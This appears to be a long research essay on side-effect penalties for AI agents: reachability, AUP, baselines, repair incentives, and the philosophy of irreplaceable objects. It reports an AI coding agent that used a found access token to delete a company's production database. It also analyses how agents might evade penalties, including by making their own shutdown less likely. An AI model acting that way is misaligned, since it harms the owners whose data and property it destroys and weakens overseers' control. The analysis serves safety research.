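This proposal would handle some versions of the bucket example well. If the water is going into a swimming pool, the difference in salts soon disappears among much larger movements of water. If it is going into a nuclear reactor that will explode when the salts are wrong, the difference leads to a large and predictable change, so the robot should leave the bucket alone. The commenter called the proposal a rough sketch and was not confident it would work.

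Armstrong objected that people's ideas of what is similar enough do not match those in physics. Someone who needs a liquid of any kind might accept purple alcohol in place of the water in the bucket, but no replacement is acceptable if the water is a dead husband's bathwater. Which replacements are acceptable depends on what people want from the bucket, and a list of quantities that are good for prediction need not reflect that.

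The proposal has a similar difficulty with vases. The commenter noted that the crystal structure of a rock could be a good quantity because it stays much the same for years. The fine structure of a ceramic vase would presumably qualify too. The robot would then distinguish an inherited vase from an imperfect copy, but it would do the same for every mass-produced mug in the house. It would not distinguish the vase from a perfect duplicate, because the two would match on every such quantity.

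### Measuring how similar states are

An encoding doesn't have to make every distinction absolute. In an appendix to their paper, Krakovna and colleagues define a version of reachability for large environments, where an agent may never reach exactly the state s but could reach something similar. It uses a distance δ between states:

R(x; s) = the maximum, over all policies, of the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of (1 − γ)γᵗ × E[e^(−δ(xₜ, s))]

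Here xₜ is the agent's state after t steps, starting from x. The term e^(−δ) is 1 if that state is at distance 0 from s and approaches 0 as the distance grows. The agent therefore scores well by getting close to s quickly and staying there. The undiscounted version is the highest value of e^(−δ) that the agent can maintain in the long run.

Suppose the designer uses the undiscounted version with the three-state encoding and sets the distance between the original and the duplicate to D. After the exchange, the robot can get no closer to the original than the duplicate, so the reachability of the original falls from 1 to e^(−D). The other two states remain fully reachable, so the penalty is (1 − e^(−D))/3.

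| Distance D between original and duplicate | Penalty after the exchange |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.211 |
| Infinite | 0.333 |

The method can therefore represent the view that a duplicate is nearly as good as the original, which neither of the two earlier encodings could. But the designer has to choose D, because the formula doesn't determine it. The penalty is more than six times as large when D is 1 as when it is 0.1.

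A purely physical distance would be a poor guide. TurnTrout rejected measuring impact by how far particles move because random events throughout the universe would dominate the total. Arbital considers a more general distance between outcomes, which would apply whether an AI represents the world in atoms, quarks or something like chess moves. Even with such a distance, an AI that cured cancer might try to reduce its impact by keeping the number of deaths unchanged.

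A distance based on bisimulation is more promising, because it ignores details that affect neither rewards nor what happens next. It combines the difference in immediate reward between two states with the distance between the states that are likely to follow. Such distances take a lot of computation to calculate exactly, so Ferns and colleagues looked for faster methods. The distance reflects whatever the reward function already implies about duplicates. If the reward is for having any vase, the distance between the original and the duplicate is 0. If the reward is for having the original, the distance is the largest possible, because the rewards differ now and will keep differing for as long as the robot waits.

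Similarity-based reachability also gives odd results when states are whole histories. Krakovna and colleagues prove that it equals ordinary reachability if the distance is 0 between a state and itself and infinite between any two different states. The proof assumes that an agent can stay in a state it reaches, but a history grows at every step, so the agent is in each one for only a moment. In the discounted version, every reachability is therefore 1 − γ times its ordinary value. In the undiscounted version, every reachability is 0, because in the long run the agent is never in the target history. No action can then reduce reachability, so the penalty for every action is 0.

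### Labelled and unlabelled vases

Philosophers have a closely related debate about whether two possibilities can differ only in which individual is which. Haecceitism, named from a medieval Latin word for "thisness", is the view that they can. If two exactly similar vases stand on a shelf, one on the left and one on the right, a haecceitist can say that the reverse arrangement would be a different possibility, while an opponent can say that it is the same possibility described again. An encoding has two states here if it labels each vase, and one state if it has no labels.

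Labeling identical objects also changes how much each breakage counts. Suppose a room contains a hundred identical vases that nobody can repair. If the encoding labels each vase, the first breakage again counts for more than all the others combined. Without labels, the encoding records only the number of intact vases, from 0 to 100, so there are 101 states. Each breakage makes one more state unreachable and adds 1/101 to the undiscounted relative reachability penalty.

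Dropping the labels therefore makes the penalty grow steadily with the number of broken vases, as most people would want for mass-produced vases. It also makes the inherited vase count as just one of the hundred. A designer could keep a label for that vase and count the other ninety-nine, but would first need to know which one was inherited.

A designer can use the three-state encoding without accepting haecceitism. The room with the original and the room with the duplicate have different pasts, because only one of them contains the vase that the grandmother owned. For two states to differ only in which vase is which, the other vase would have to have been there all along, with the same maker, owner and place on the table. It is hard to see why the granddaughter would care about that difference.

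The label "original" in the three-state encoding is best understood as a short history of the vase. It records only that this vase has been in the room since the start, and not other facts, such as who last dusted it or which way it faced on a given day. Recording all of them would lead back towards an encoding in which nothing can be undone.

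## Damage that could be undone but is not

Suppose a mended vase is as good as one that never broke, so it makes no difference whether it is the same vase. The two-state encoding then records everything that matters. Relative reachability and AUP can still fail, because both take a maximum over policies, while the robot follows whichever policy is best for its own reward, and that policy may leave the vase broken.

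### Cheap damage for skilled robots

Change the constructed example so that the robot can mend a broken vase in k steps, and ignore the half-glued stages in between. Breaking the vase then lowers the reachability of "vase present" from 1 to γᵏ. Averaged over the two states, the penalty while the vase is broken is

(1 − γᵏ)/2

| Steps needed to mend the vase | Penalty with γ = 0.99 | Penalty without discounting |
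|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.317 | 0 |
| Nobody can mend it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without discounting, the robot incurs no penalty for breaking anything it knows how to mend. With discounting, the penalty depends on the robot's skill. If an upgrade cuts the repair time from 100 steps to one, the penalty falls by a factor of about 63, although the damage is the same. With β set to 100, it falls from 31.7 points per step to 0.5. This would be reasonable if the skilled robot always mended what it broke, since the owner would have the vase back sooner, but the penalty is just as low if the robot never mends anything.

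AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, so it would penalize a robot for becoming better at repairs, but not for repair skills it already has. AUP compares acting with waiting from the same state, and a robot that learned to mend vases in training can mend them in either case. Turner and colleagues suggest taking auxiliary functions from an agent's earlier training, for example in handling vases, so that it will later avoid damaging them. If that training also taught a robot to mend vases quickly, the robot would expect to lose very little by breaking one.

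Even an ability gained during the task can escape the penalty. Suppose the robot finds a tube of glue while the vase is still intact, and the auxiliary functions reward only the condition of the vase. From an intact vase, the best policy is either to leave it alone or to break it and leave it broken. Neither uses glue, so finding the glue changes no attainable value and carries no penalty. If the vase were already broken and the robot had no other way to mend it, the same glue would raise the attainable value of having a vase from 0 to γᵏ, and AUP would penalize the robot. The robot could therefore acquire the glue without penalty before breaking the vase, but not afterwards. An auxiliary function that rewarded having glue would penalize the robot for acquiring it even while the vase was intact, but only once, and the robot could then break vases with little penalty.

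### When the repair never happens

In the simplest case, the robot gains more from continuing its task than from repairing the damage. If a shortcut through the vase is worth two points and the damage carries a one-time penalty of half a point, the robot takes the shortcut. If repairing the vase would then take a step and earn nothing, the robot leaves it broken.

A designer could try calculating reachability from the policy the robot will actually follow. After the vase breaks, the reachability of an intact vase would be γᵏ if the robot's policy includes mending it and 0 otherwise, so a robot that planned to leave the pieces would get the full penalty of 0.5. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest predicting delayed effects by simulating the agent's current policy instead of inaction. They point out that an agent cannot plan its landing from a jump if the simulation has it do nothing after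 jumping.

A robot's own policy leads to very few states. If the robot jammed the lock of a cupboard that it never planned to open, "cupboard open" would have a reachability of 0 under that policy both before and after, so the penalty would not reflect that the owner can no longer open it. Taking the maximum over policies allows the measures to protect options that nobody is using yet, so a designer who drops the maximum loses much of the reason for using the measures.

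In the second case, the robot would have mended the vase, but someone switches it off first. If the world model includes a probability q of shutdown before each step, the reachability of the intact vase after breakage is ((1 − q)γ)ᵏ. For a ten-step repair and a 5 percent risk per step, the penalty rises from 0.048 to 0.229. This is a better estimate of the harm, but the robot can now also reduce its penalty by making shutdown less likely. A penalty on losses alone may not prevent this, as the off-switch tests by Krakovna and colleagues showed.

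The third case is a repair that only the robot can make. If the robot can mend the vase in one step and the owner can't mend it at all, a penalty based on the robot's abilities is 0.005, and one based on the owner's is 0.5. If only the owner can mend it, the two penalties are swapped. An owner who can tell the robot to mend the vase has lost little, as long as the robot obeys and keeps working. But if she gets rid of the robot because it keeps breaking things, she can no longer get them repaired.

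### Which baseline rewards mending

The baseline determines whether the robot has a reason to repair the vase. Suppose the robot breaks the vase on the first of 100 steps and can mend it in one step. The table gives the robot's total relative reachability penalty before multiplying by β.

| Baseline | Robot leaves the pieces | Robot mends the vase at once |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction from the beginning | 0.5 | 0.005 |
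| Stepwise inaction | 0.005 | 0.01 |

If the baseline is inaction from the beginning, the room is always compared with one where the vase is intact, so the robot is penalized 0.005 at every step until it mends the vase. If β is 100 and the robot loses one point for a step away from its work, mending is worthwhile whenever more than two steps remain. Without discounting, the incentive disappears because the penalty for a mendable vase is 0. It can also disappear if the episode ends as soon as the robot finishes its task, since finishing also stops the penalty.

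Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized once for breaking the vase. At the next step, the baseline is a robot that waits beside the pieces. Mending the vase puts the state "vase broken" one step away, so the reachability of that state falls from 1 to 0.99 and the robot is penalized another 0.005. This tiny penalty is a reason not to mend the vase.

AUP can discourage mending much more strongly. Under an auxiliary function that rewards having a vase, each step of the repair slightly raises the attainable value, and AUP penalizes each rise. On a scale where a permanent reward is worth 1, the penalties for a k-step repair add up to 1 − γᵏ, the same as the penalty for breaking the vase. For a 100-step repair, the robot receives a penalty of 0.634 for breaking the vase and another 0.634 for mending it, before AUP's scaling.

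Daniel Filan describes a case with higher stakes, which he credits to Adam Gleave. A system building a nuclear power plant has done enough for the plant to start operating soon, but it hasn't added the safety features, and without them the plant will release dangerous radiation. Under stepwise inaction, the release would now happen by default, so preventing it counts as an impact. If the baseline is inaction from the beginning, there would have been no plant and no radiation, so adding the safety features brings the world closer to the baseline, and dismantling the plant would bring it closer still.

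Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should undo things it did only as a means to its goal, such as opening the front door to go shopping, but not the consequences of achieving the goal, such as a rescued vase remaining intact. If the designer has a causal graph, which shows what causes what, the designer could bar the agent from interfering with the effects of the goal and allow it to undo everything else. This rule works for the broken vase, since the breakage isn't an effect of the robot reaching the far side of the room. It seems to fail for the power plant, because the radiation is an effect of having a working plant. The rule would therefore forbid preventing the radiation unless the designer had made safety part of the goal.

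The 2020 work on future tasks had instead proposed keeping the original inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where its task is complete, which gives it a reason not to undo its own work. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough for this could also outweigh serious side effects, and that many tasks have no definite end. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

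### Rules that require restoration

Weld and Etzioni's "restore" constraint depends on what has actually happened by the end of a plan. If the designer applies it to the vase, the robot may break the vase and mend it, but it may not leave the pieces on the floor when it could have mended them. The stricter "dont-disturb" constraint would forbid it from breaking the vase at all.

Their planning program works in two phases:

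1. It finds a plan that achieves the goal and satisfies every "dont-disturb" constraint, without considering tidiness.
2. It checks each action in the plan for violations of "restore", adds a cleanup goal for each one, and extends the plan to meet as many of these goals as it can. It checks the cleanup actions too, because wiping a counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor.

If the program cannot find a way to meet a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and moves on to the next. "Restore" therefore gives weak protection against permanent damage. A robot that cannot mend vases could break one, drop the cleanup goal and carry on. Reachability penalizes permanent damage heavily but may not make the robot repair anything, so the two would complement each other. Weld and Etzioni intended "dont-disturb" to cover the worst damage.

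Another problem is that the program considers tidiness only in the second phase. By then it may already have chosen an action that makes a permanent mess, even if another action would have achieved the goal without one. Weld and Etzioni had not seen this in the cases they investigated, and thought this was because most software commands and kitchen messes are easy to reverse. They also assumed that the agent knows the whole initial state and is the only cause of change. In practice, someone may cancel the plan before the cleanup begins.

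Learned reset policies make restoration part of training. In a method from Eysenbach and colleagues, the agent learns one policy for its task and another for returning to the kinds of states in which it started. It avoids an action if the estimated value of returning afterwards is too low. This estimate is less hypothetical than a maximum over all policies because it concerns a policy the agent has practised. However, the agent runs the reset policy so that it can try the task again. After training, it has no reason to tidy up unless the designer still has it run that policy. The reset policy also earns reward for reaching a state that looks like a starting state, so it could earn that reward with a duplicate vase in place of the original.

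### The PocketOS deletion

Software agents already cause damage of this kind. On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. PocketOS's founder, Crane, recounted in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, found an access token in an unrelated file, and deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single command to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

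Whether the data could be restored depended on who was trying. The agent had no command to undo the deletion. Crane could restore only a three-month-old backup, because the newer ones seemed to have been deleted with the volume. Railway also kept offsite backups for disasters. Abdelwahab writes in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that Railway used its systems to restore all the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April post announcing the recovery.

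The delay still caused harm. On the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

An agent that had read Railway's documentation would have had good reason to think the deletion was permanent. In the Railway support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told another customer that this command deleted a volume immediately and permanently. Customers who deleted a volume through the website could undo the deletion within 48 hours. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to deletions by command. That window would probably have been long enough for Crane, who contacted the company within ten minutes.

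The window is a sensible safeguard, but it could make an agent with a reachability penalty more willing to delete things. For 48 hours, one command would restore the data, so the deletion looks almost harmless. If nobody gives that command, the loss becomes permanent. The correction for delayed effects from Krakovna and colleagues, which averages reachability over a simulated future of inaction, should allow for the deadline. If the window lasts m steps and the only states are "data present" and "data deleted", the penalty for deletion is

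(1 − γ(1 − γᵐ))/2

With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.31 for an agent that acts once an hour. For an agent that acts once a second, the window lasts 172,800 steps and the penalty is 0.005. The faster agent discounts the deadline almost to zero, although the owner has the same two days to notice.

### Undo for software agents

Several recent systems let agents reverse their actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from its changes to the outside world, which may be only partly reversible. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together from a checkpoint and keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent to use when it tries again.

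*POLAR* (2026) works out a sequence of recovery actions before an agent acts, so that people can inspect it before approving the agent's proposed action. The sequence is stronger evidence than a reachability score because it identifies a particular route back, but it is still only a plan for a repair. *POLAR* also describes two systems that carry out repairs. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a job and runs these actions in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS records executed actions in a stack and uses a severity score to decide whether to keep a group of changes or have an "Undo Agent" reverse them.

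A failed job is a natural trigger for restoration, but successful jobs often have side effects too. A robot that breaks the vase but reaches the far side of the room has completed its job, so a system like SagaLLM would not start a repair. STRATUS would reverse the damage only if its severity score counted the broken vase.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes, from those with no effect to those that nobody can reverse. An action counts as restorable only if it meets three conditions:

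- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- The party taking the action can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The PocketOS deletion does not meet the second condition, because recovery required Railway's help. For restorable actions, Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting the agent act and then notify someone. The notification gives a person the chance to ask for restoration, which classifying the action as restorable does not guarantee by itself.

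It is also hard to judge which actions are restorable. Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry of 536 tools listed 31 as restorable. Sufi then reviewed a sample that included all 31, mostly by approving ratings proposed by an AI, and rated only two tools restorable. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery. This suggests that even people working from the same definitions can disagree about whose ability counts, though the review was not an independent check of the registry.

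Their experiments also show that a successful restoration can do damage. In one, an agent edited a file, somebody else later edited a different paragraph, and the experimenters then undid the agent's change. Putting back a saved copy of the whole file erased the later edit in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both sets of changes, removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's in all four. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

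The two methods correspond to different baselines. Restoring the saved copy returns the file to its starting state, while merging tries to produce the file that would exist if the agent had done nothing. An agent penalized for departing from the starting state would therefore do best to restore the saved copy, even though this erases the other person's work.

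## Restored copies and objects that cannot be replaced

Suppose a designer ensures that whenever the robot breaks a vase, it promptly puts an intact one on the table. Someone who only needs a place for flowers then has everything she had before. But someone who inherited the vase from her grandmother may have lost something for good, because the new vase might be a duplicate.

### What a duplicate lacks

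A vase's usefulness for holding flowers is a replaceable value, since another vase could be just as useful. Irreplaceable value is value that no duplicate would have. Grau, in *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, introduces the idea with the example of a dog called Missy, whose owners hoped to clone her through a $2.3 million research project. They accepted that the clone would not be Missy, but they wanted to go on loving in the new dog what they had loved in her. Grau imagines Missy objecting that this treats her like a toaster oven, and asking why her family's love should now follow her qualities to another dog when it had lasted through years of changes in her coat and temper.

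In Grau's main thought experiment, a close friend is about to move permanently to another planet, where she will do just as well as she would have here. An exact physical and psychological duplicate will take over her job and friendships. Most people would find this disturbing, although the duplicate has every quality they liked in their friend. Grau uses "unique value" for the value people give something when they are reluctant to accept even an exactly similar substitute. People can value something in this way without believing that duplicates are impossible. Grau mentions the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who thought that meeting an exact duplicate of his daughter would not persuade him that he had been wrong to love her as he did.

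If a vase and its perfect duplicate differ in value, the difference must come from something outside them. The philosopher G. E. Moore held that intrinsic value depends only on a thing's own nature, so two exactly similar things must have the same amount. Grau accepts this and concludes that unique value comes from a thing's relations and history. A child's crude drawing may have little intrinsic value, yet a parent can treasure it for its own sake and refuse a copy. Grau also cites Shelly Kagan's example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Another pen from the same workshop might write equally well, but it would lack that history.

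Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, disagrees with Grau and classes this value as intrinsic, tracing it to good-making properties that nothing could ever have again. If the Mona Lisa burned, new masterpieces might restore the world's total value without fully replacing what was lost. Whether the value is called intrinsic makes little difference to a robot, because a copy of the Mona Lisa would not be enough on either account.

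A complication that matters more in practice is that several objects can share the history that makes them valuable. Grau points out that one Jimi Hendrix fan might care about the guitar he played at Woodstock, while another might be happy with any guitar he played. A newly made duplicate would disappoint both. Grau therefore reserves "unique value" for things whose relevant history nothing else shares. Erich Hatala Matthes discusses the guitars in The Creativity Post's *The Value of Authenticity and Irreplaceability* and adds the example of Degas's paintings of ballet dancers, each of which may be equally precious. Matthes has argued that people value historic things for the connection they give with the past, and that several objects can often give the same connection. If the grandmother left two vases and the granddaughter would be happy with either on the table, a robot that broke one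 could put out the other. The robot would have to know which vases the grandmother had owned, but it wouldn't have to tell those two apart.

### Reasons to keep the original

G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a general bias towards keeping valuable things, even when a replacement would have greater value. Cohen describes two ways of valuing something other than for the amount or type of value in it. A person can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to her. A museum visitor might value an ancient vase in the first way without any personal tie to it, while the granddaughter has a personal tie as well. Cohen briefly adds that people must accept some things as given instead of reshaping everything. The review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that the bias is not absolute, so a conservative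 of Cohen's kind could still give up a vase to save a life.

Reinforcement learning agents maximize a total, which seems to conflict with Cohen's view. However, *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass, 2021) argues that a value maximizer can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of value. Suppose the original vase is worth 10 for its beauty and 5 for its history. A maximizer would then keep it over a finer new vase worth 12. An ordinary reward function could make a robot do the same, as long as the robot's states recorded the history. But this maximizer would trade the original for any vase worth 16, whereas Cohen distinguishes valuing a thing from valuing the value in it. Since Cohen's bias toward keeping existing things also has limits, a robot with that bias and a maximizing robot might behave alike in most homes.

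Robert Elliot made the best-known argument about restoration in "Faking Nature" (1982). Mining companies sometimes promise to restore a landscape once they have finished with it. Elliot argued that even a perfect restoration would lack part of a wild landscape's value, which comes from its having arisen without human design. He compared the restored version to a forged painting. The argument depends only on the difference in origin, so it applies even when the restoration is done openly and, unlike a forgery, deceives nobody. Elliot did not deny that restoring the land is better than leaving it damaged.

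In *Historical Environmental Values*, Scoville (2013) uses a distinction that also applies to the vase. On an end-state view, nature has value for properties such as complexity or diversity, while on a historical view its value depends partly on how it came about. The two-state encoding builds in an end-state view of vases. Scoville thinks that defenders of historical views still need to clarify which history counts, how it should guide decisions, and how much weight it should get against end-state considerations. A designer who wanted to protect heirlooms would face the same three questions and could not answer any of them just by pointing out that an heirloom is old.

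### Reasons to accept a replacement

Most goods are replaceable, and a robot that treated every mug as irreplaceable would be useless. Grau's examples of replaceable goods include a dollar bill and an ornate frying pan, which someone may enjoy for its own sake and still exchange for a similar one. Attachment to objects can also be misguided. Matthes warns of "the hoarder's mistake", which few people would want a robot to encourage.

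Some philosophers have doubted that people should be attached to particular things, or even to particular people. In Plato's *Symposium*, the priestess Diotima teaches that people love only the good, so a lover who sees the same beauty elsewhere should loosen his attachment to one body. Pascal argued that if a man loves a woman for her beauty, he will stop loving her if smallpox destroys it without killing her. He concluded that people love only qualities, since the alternative seemed to be loving a bare self with no qualities, which he thought absurd.

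Grau answers with Saul Kripke's remark that a table is brown and wooden but is neither a bundle of qualities nor a featureless something behind them. In the same way, one can love the particular person who has the qualities. Reasons for love are a harder problem, because if a woman's sense of humour is a reason to love her, it seems to be an equally good reason to love her duplicate. Grau replies that attachment can be partly unreasoned without being irrational, and that lovers share a history nobody else can have. The problem is easier for heirlooms, because "my grandmother owned it" is a general reason that applies to everything she owned but not to a duplicate.

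Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, offers a more modest reason for keeping things. People become attached to objects in their lives, even objects of fairly neutral value, and severing an attachment is painful. This explains well why somebody keeps an ugly old chair, but it seems to justify less than the granddaughter would want. If the robot exchanged her vase and she never found out, she would feel no pain, so the exchange would do her no harm of this kind.

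Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters even in the survival of persons. In one of his thought experiments, surgeons move each half of a patient's brain into a new body, and either half is enough for him to survive. If only one transplant works, he survives. If both work, two people wake up with equal claims to be him, and they can't both be him. Yet each is related to him exactly as the sole survivor would have been, so it would be strange if the second success were as bad for him as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. On his view, being destroyed and replicated would be about as good as ordinary survival.

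Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, argues that personal identity has no moral importance. On almost any account, he says, whether someone at one time is the same person as someone at another sometimes depends on outside facts, such as what happened to the other half of the brain, and nothing of moral importance could depend on facts like that.

Part of Parfit's argument carries over to objects. Whether a ship rebuilt from old planks is the ship of Theseus may also depend on something outside it, such as whether a repaired ship is still sailing, and that makes identity alone seem odd to treasure. But Parfit replaced identity with a relation that a duplicate person would have, while the granddaughter cares about a relation that the duplicate vase lacks, because her grandmother never owned the duplicate. If vases could divide like amoebae, both halves would come from her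 grandmother's vase, and she could reasonably treasure both without deciding which was the original. Kowalczyk notes that his arguments allow value to depend on other relations between people at different times. Parfit's argument is therefore a strong objection to caring about strict identity but a weak one to caring about an object's history.

### Experiments with copying machines

Psychologists have tested whether people accept perfect duplicates. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed children aged three to six a scientific-looking machine that seemed to copy any object, while a hidden accomplice supplied the replicas. Some children had an attachment object, such as a soft toy they slept with every night, and others put in a toy they merely liked. University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* reports that a quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy their attachment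 object, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. The Psychologist puts the number of refusals at four, so the group was small. Nathalia Gjersoe, who helped run the studies, recalled that children most often reacted with horror to the idea of taking home the copy.

According to *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), the children accepted an identical copy of a favourite toy more readily than one of an attachment object. A general distrust of the machine is unlikely to explain this difference, because it would have affected both. In a second study, Hood and Bloom copied a metal goblet in front of six-year-olds. Children who were told it was made of precious metal thought the copy was worth as much, while those told it had belonged to the Queen often thought the original was worth more.

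*Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments on how adults judge art in hypothetical stories. *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes two of them. In one, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half heard that two artists had painted the scene by coincidence, and tended to give the paintings similar values. The others heard that one artist had copied the other, and tended to give the copy an especially low value and the first painting an especially high one. In another experiment, 256 people read about someone making either a bronze sculpture or a piece of furniture, by hand or with machinery. Handwork raised the value of the sculpture much more than the value of the furniture, and the effect was larger when the sculptor made only one.

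Newman and Bloom proposed that people value the original both as a creative performance and because they feel that the artist's touch has passed something of the artist into it, a belief psychologists call contagion. *Study finds 'magical contagion' spreads creator's essence to pieces, adding value* (2014) reports on later work by Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith, who think people see a Picasso more as a person than as an object. People also distinguish between an exact replica made by the artist and one made by somebody else.

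Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, asked 241 adults in the United States and India about a machine that makes exact copies. Each person rated one object and its duplicate. Each score below is the average of three answers, on a scale from 0 to 100: the object's price as a share of the original's stated value, how much the person would like to own it, and whether it belonged in a museum.

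| Object | US, original | US, copy | India, original | India, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 75.8 | 38.5 | 69.9 | 57.0 |
| John F. Kennedy's sweater | 78.5 | 28.6 | 59.9 | 49.1 |
| Dinosaur bone | 83.6 | 43.9 | 73.0 | 45.0 |
| Moon rock | 79.8 | 49.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 |

Americans gave the copy of the painting about half of the original's score, and Indians gave it about four-fifths. Among Indians, the difference between the original sweater and its copy was not statistically significant. The two groups differed much less over the bone and the rock, whose value does not come from a particular person. Gjersoe and colleagues attributed the contrast to American individualism. They then repeated the experiment with 609 people, replacing Kennedy with each person's favourite living celebrity, in case some Indians did not know or care about him. The pattern held, except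 that Indians now also valued the original sweater above the copy. Hood and Newman were among the researchers, so this was not an independent test of their earlier work.

Another team surveyed 286 visitors to a museum exhibition of tapestries by Grayson Perry (Liao, Meskin and Fletcher 2020, *The Vanity of Small Differences*). Perry had designed the tapestries on a computer, and a Belgian firm had woven eight of each by machine. Visitors who agreed more strongly that the tapestries held Perry's "true essence" also rated them higher as art. Visitors who thought the tapestries rarer did not, although rarity did matter to 199 people who answered the same questions online. The team tried to influence these beliefs by giving half the visitors the production details first, but this had little effect, and some visitors flipped through the pages despite the instructions, so the museum result is only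 a correlation. Still, ratings of the tapestries as art have one advantage over estimates of price, which may reflect what people expect others to pay.

These studies show that many people value originals above perfect duplicates but seldom regard a duplicate as worthless. Part of this preference may come from believing that touch leaves an invisible essence behind. That belief is doubtful, although Liao and colleagues mention a philosopher, Carolyn Korsmeyer, who defends caring about touch. The part that concerns performance is better justified, because one painter did have the idea and the other copied it. The difference between the American and Indian results also suggests that a designer should not expect to find a single correct answer to how much less a duplicate is worth.

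### When the state, the object and the value come apart

A restoration can bring back a state, an object or a value without the other two. The first five cases below involve repair or copying, and in the last two the object remains throughout.

| Case | Is the state back? | Is the object back? | Is the value back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody glues a broken vase | Nearly, apart from the cracks | Plausibly, since the pieces are the same | Most of the sentimental value, less of the beauty |
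| A duplicate replaces a vase | Only if the encoding ignores which vase it is | No | The usefulness is, the heirloom's value is not |
| Somebody restores a file from backup | Yes, up to the date of the backup | It hardly matters | Usually all of it |
| Owners clone a dead pet | In part: the genes but not the memories | No | Companionship, perhaps, but not the old bond |
| A duplicate replaces a person | Yes, in body and mind | No | Not for her friends, on Grau's view; mostly, on Parfit's |
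| Experts expose a forged painting | The canvas never changed | It never left | Most of the price disappears |
| A dealer cleans an antique | It may look more as it did when new | It never left | Often less than before |

A designer can't rank restorations by appearance. The duplicate vase looks better than the glued one, but the granddaughter might well prefer the cracked vase. An owner who wanted to put flowers in it would prefer the duplicate, especially if the glued vase leaked.

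Files are the clearest example of something that keeps its value when the original is lost. The customers of PocketOS wanted their bookings back, and none of them cared which disk held them. Novels and music seem to work similarly. In an experiment reported in *Beliefs about Experiencing and Destroying Art* (Marsh and Hick, 2014), 62 people imagined being a villain who wanted to stop anyone from ever experiencing a work again. They answered that destroying the original would be enough about 10 percent of the time for paintings and sculptures, compared with 3 percent for books, plays, poems and music. The most common answer for every kind of work was that the villain would also have to destroy all copies and people's memories. In a second experiment, 32 people judged whether a work still existed after the original was lost. Nearly everyone said that the literary and musical works did, but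 far fewer said so of the visual ones. The original therefore matters more for paintings and vases than for books and music, though the difference may be smaller than philosophers of art have assumed.

With a pet, even the question about the state is difficult. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom pretended to duplicate a live hamster in front of five- and six-year-olds. The children thought that the copy had more of the hamster's physical features than of its memories. A clone certainly lacks the memories. Resistance to accepting a replacement is strongest with people. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* describes a case in which the parents of a small child, Ada, are offered another child who has every quality they value in her. A duplicate might not comfort them, and on the ordinary view of identity it would do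 nothing for Ada.

The last two cases show that an object-preservation goal can also fail. *The Disciples at Emmaus* sold as a Vermeer for £1.8 million in 1937, as Jarrett recounts, and its value plummeted when Han van Meegeren turned out to have forged it. A robot guarding the canvas would have detected no loss, because the canvas had not changed. One could reply that the painting never had the value buyers saw in it, so nothing of value was lost.

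Cleaning is a better example because it involves no mistake about the past. *Glow of grime* describes five experiments on how people judge old objects after cleaning, the first with 182 participants. It considers possible explanations including that dirt itself adds value and that people feel the present has adulterated the object, which is no longer in its historic state. A robot that had to keep an antique bronze "the same" and "intact" could scrub off the patina and pass both tests, since the bronze would never have left the shelf and no part would be missing. The owner could still lose much of what she valued.

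### Lost options and distinctive losses

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein separates two ideas that people run together when they call a harm irreversible. He begins by noting that every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because nobody can get the time back. Someone who plays tennis instead of working has lost that afternoon. Environmentalists who warn of irreversible harm must mean something more specific.

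One idea is that destroying an irreplaceable object removes an option. If people don't yet know how much they will need a forest, it can be worth paying to keep it until they find out. The economist Anthony Fisher, whom Sunstein quotes, gives three conditions under which this applies: future costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty should shrink with time, and at least one of the choices is irreversible. The reversible choice then has extra value, called option value. Suppose a shortcut through the vase would save the robot 2 points, and there is a 10 percent chance that the owner will later need a vase for something worth 50 points. If nobody can replace the vase, breaking it loses an average of 5 points, so the robot should go around. If getting a duplicate uses up only 1 point, breaking the vase loses an average of 0.1 points, which is less than the shortcut saves.

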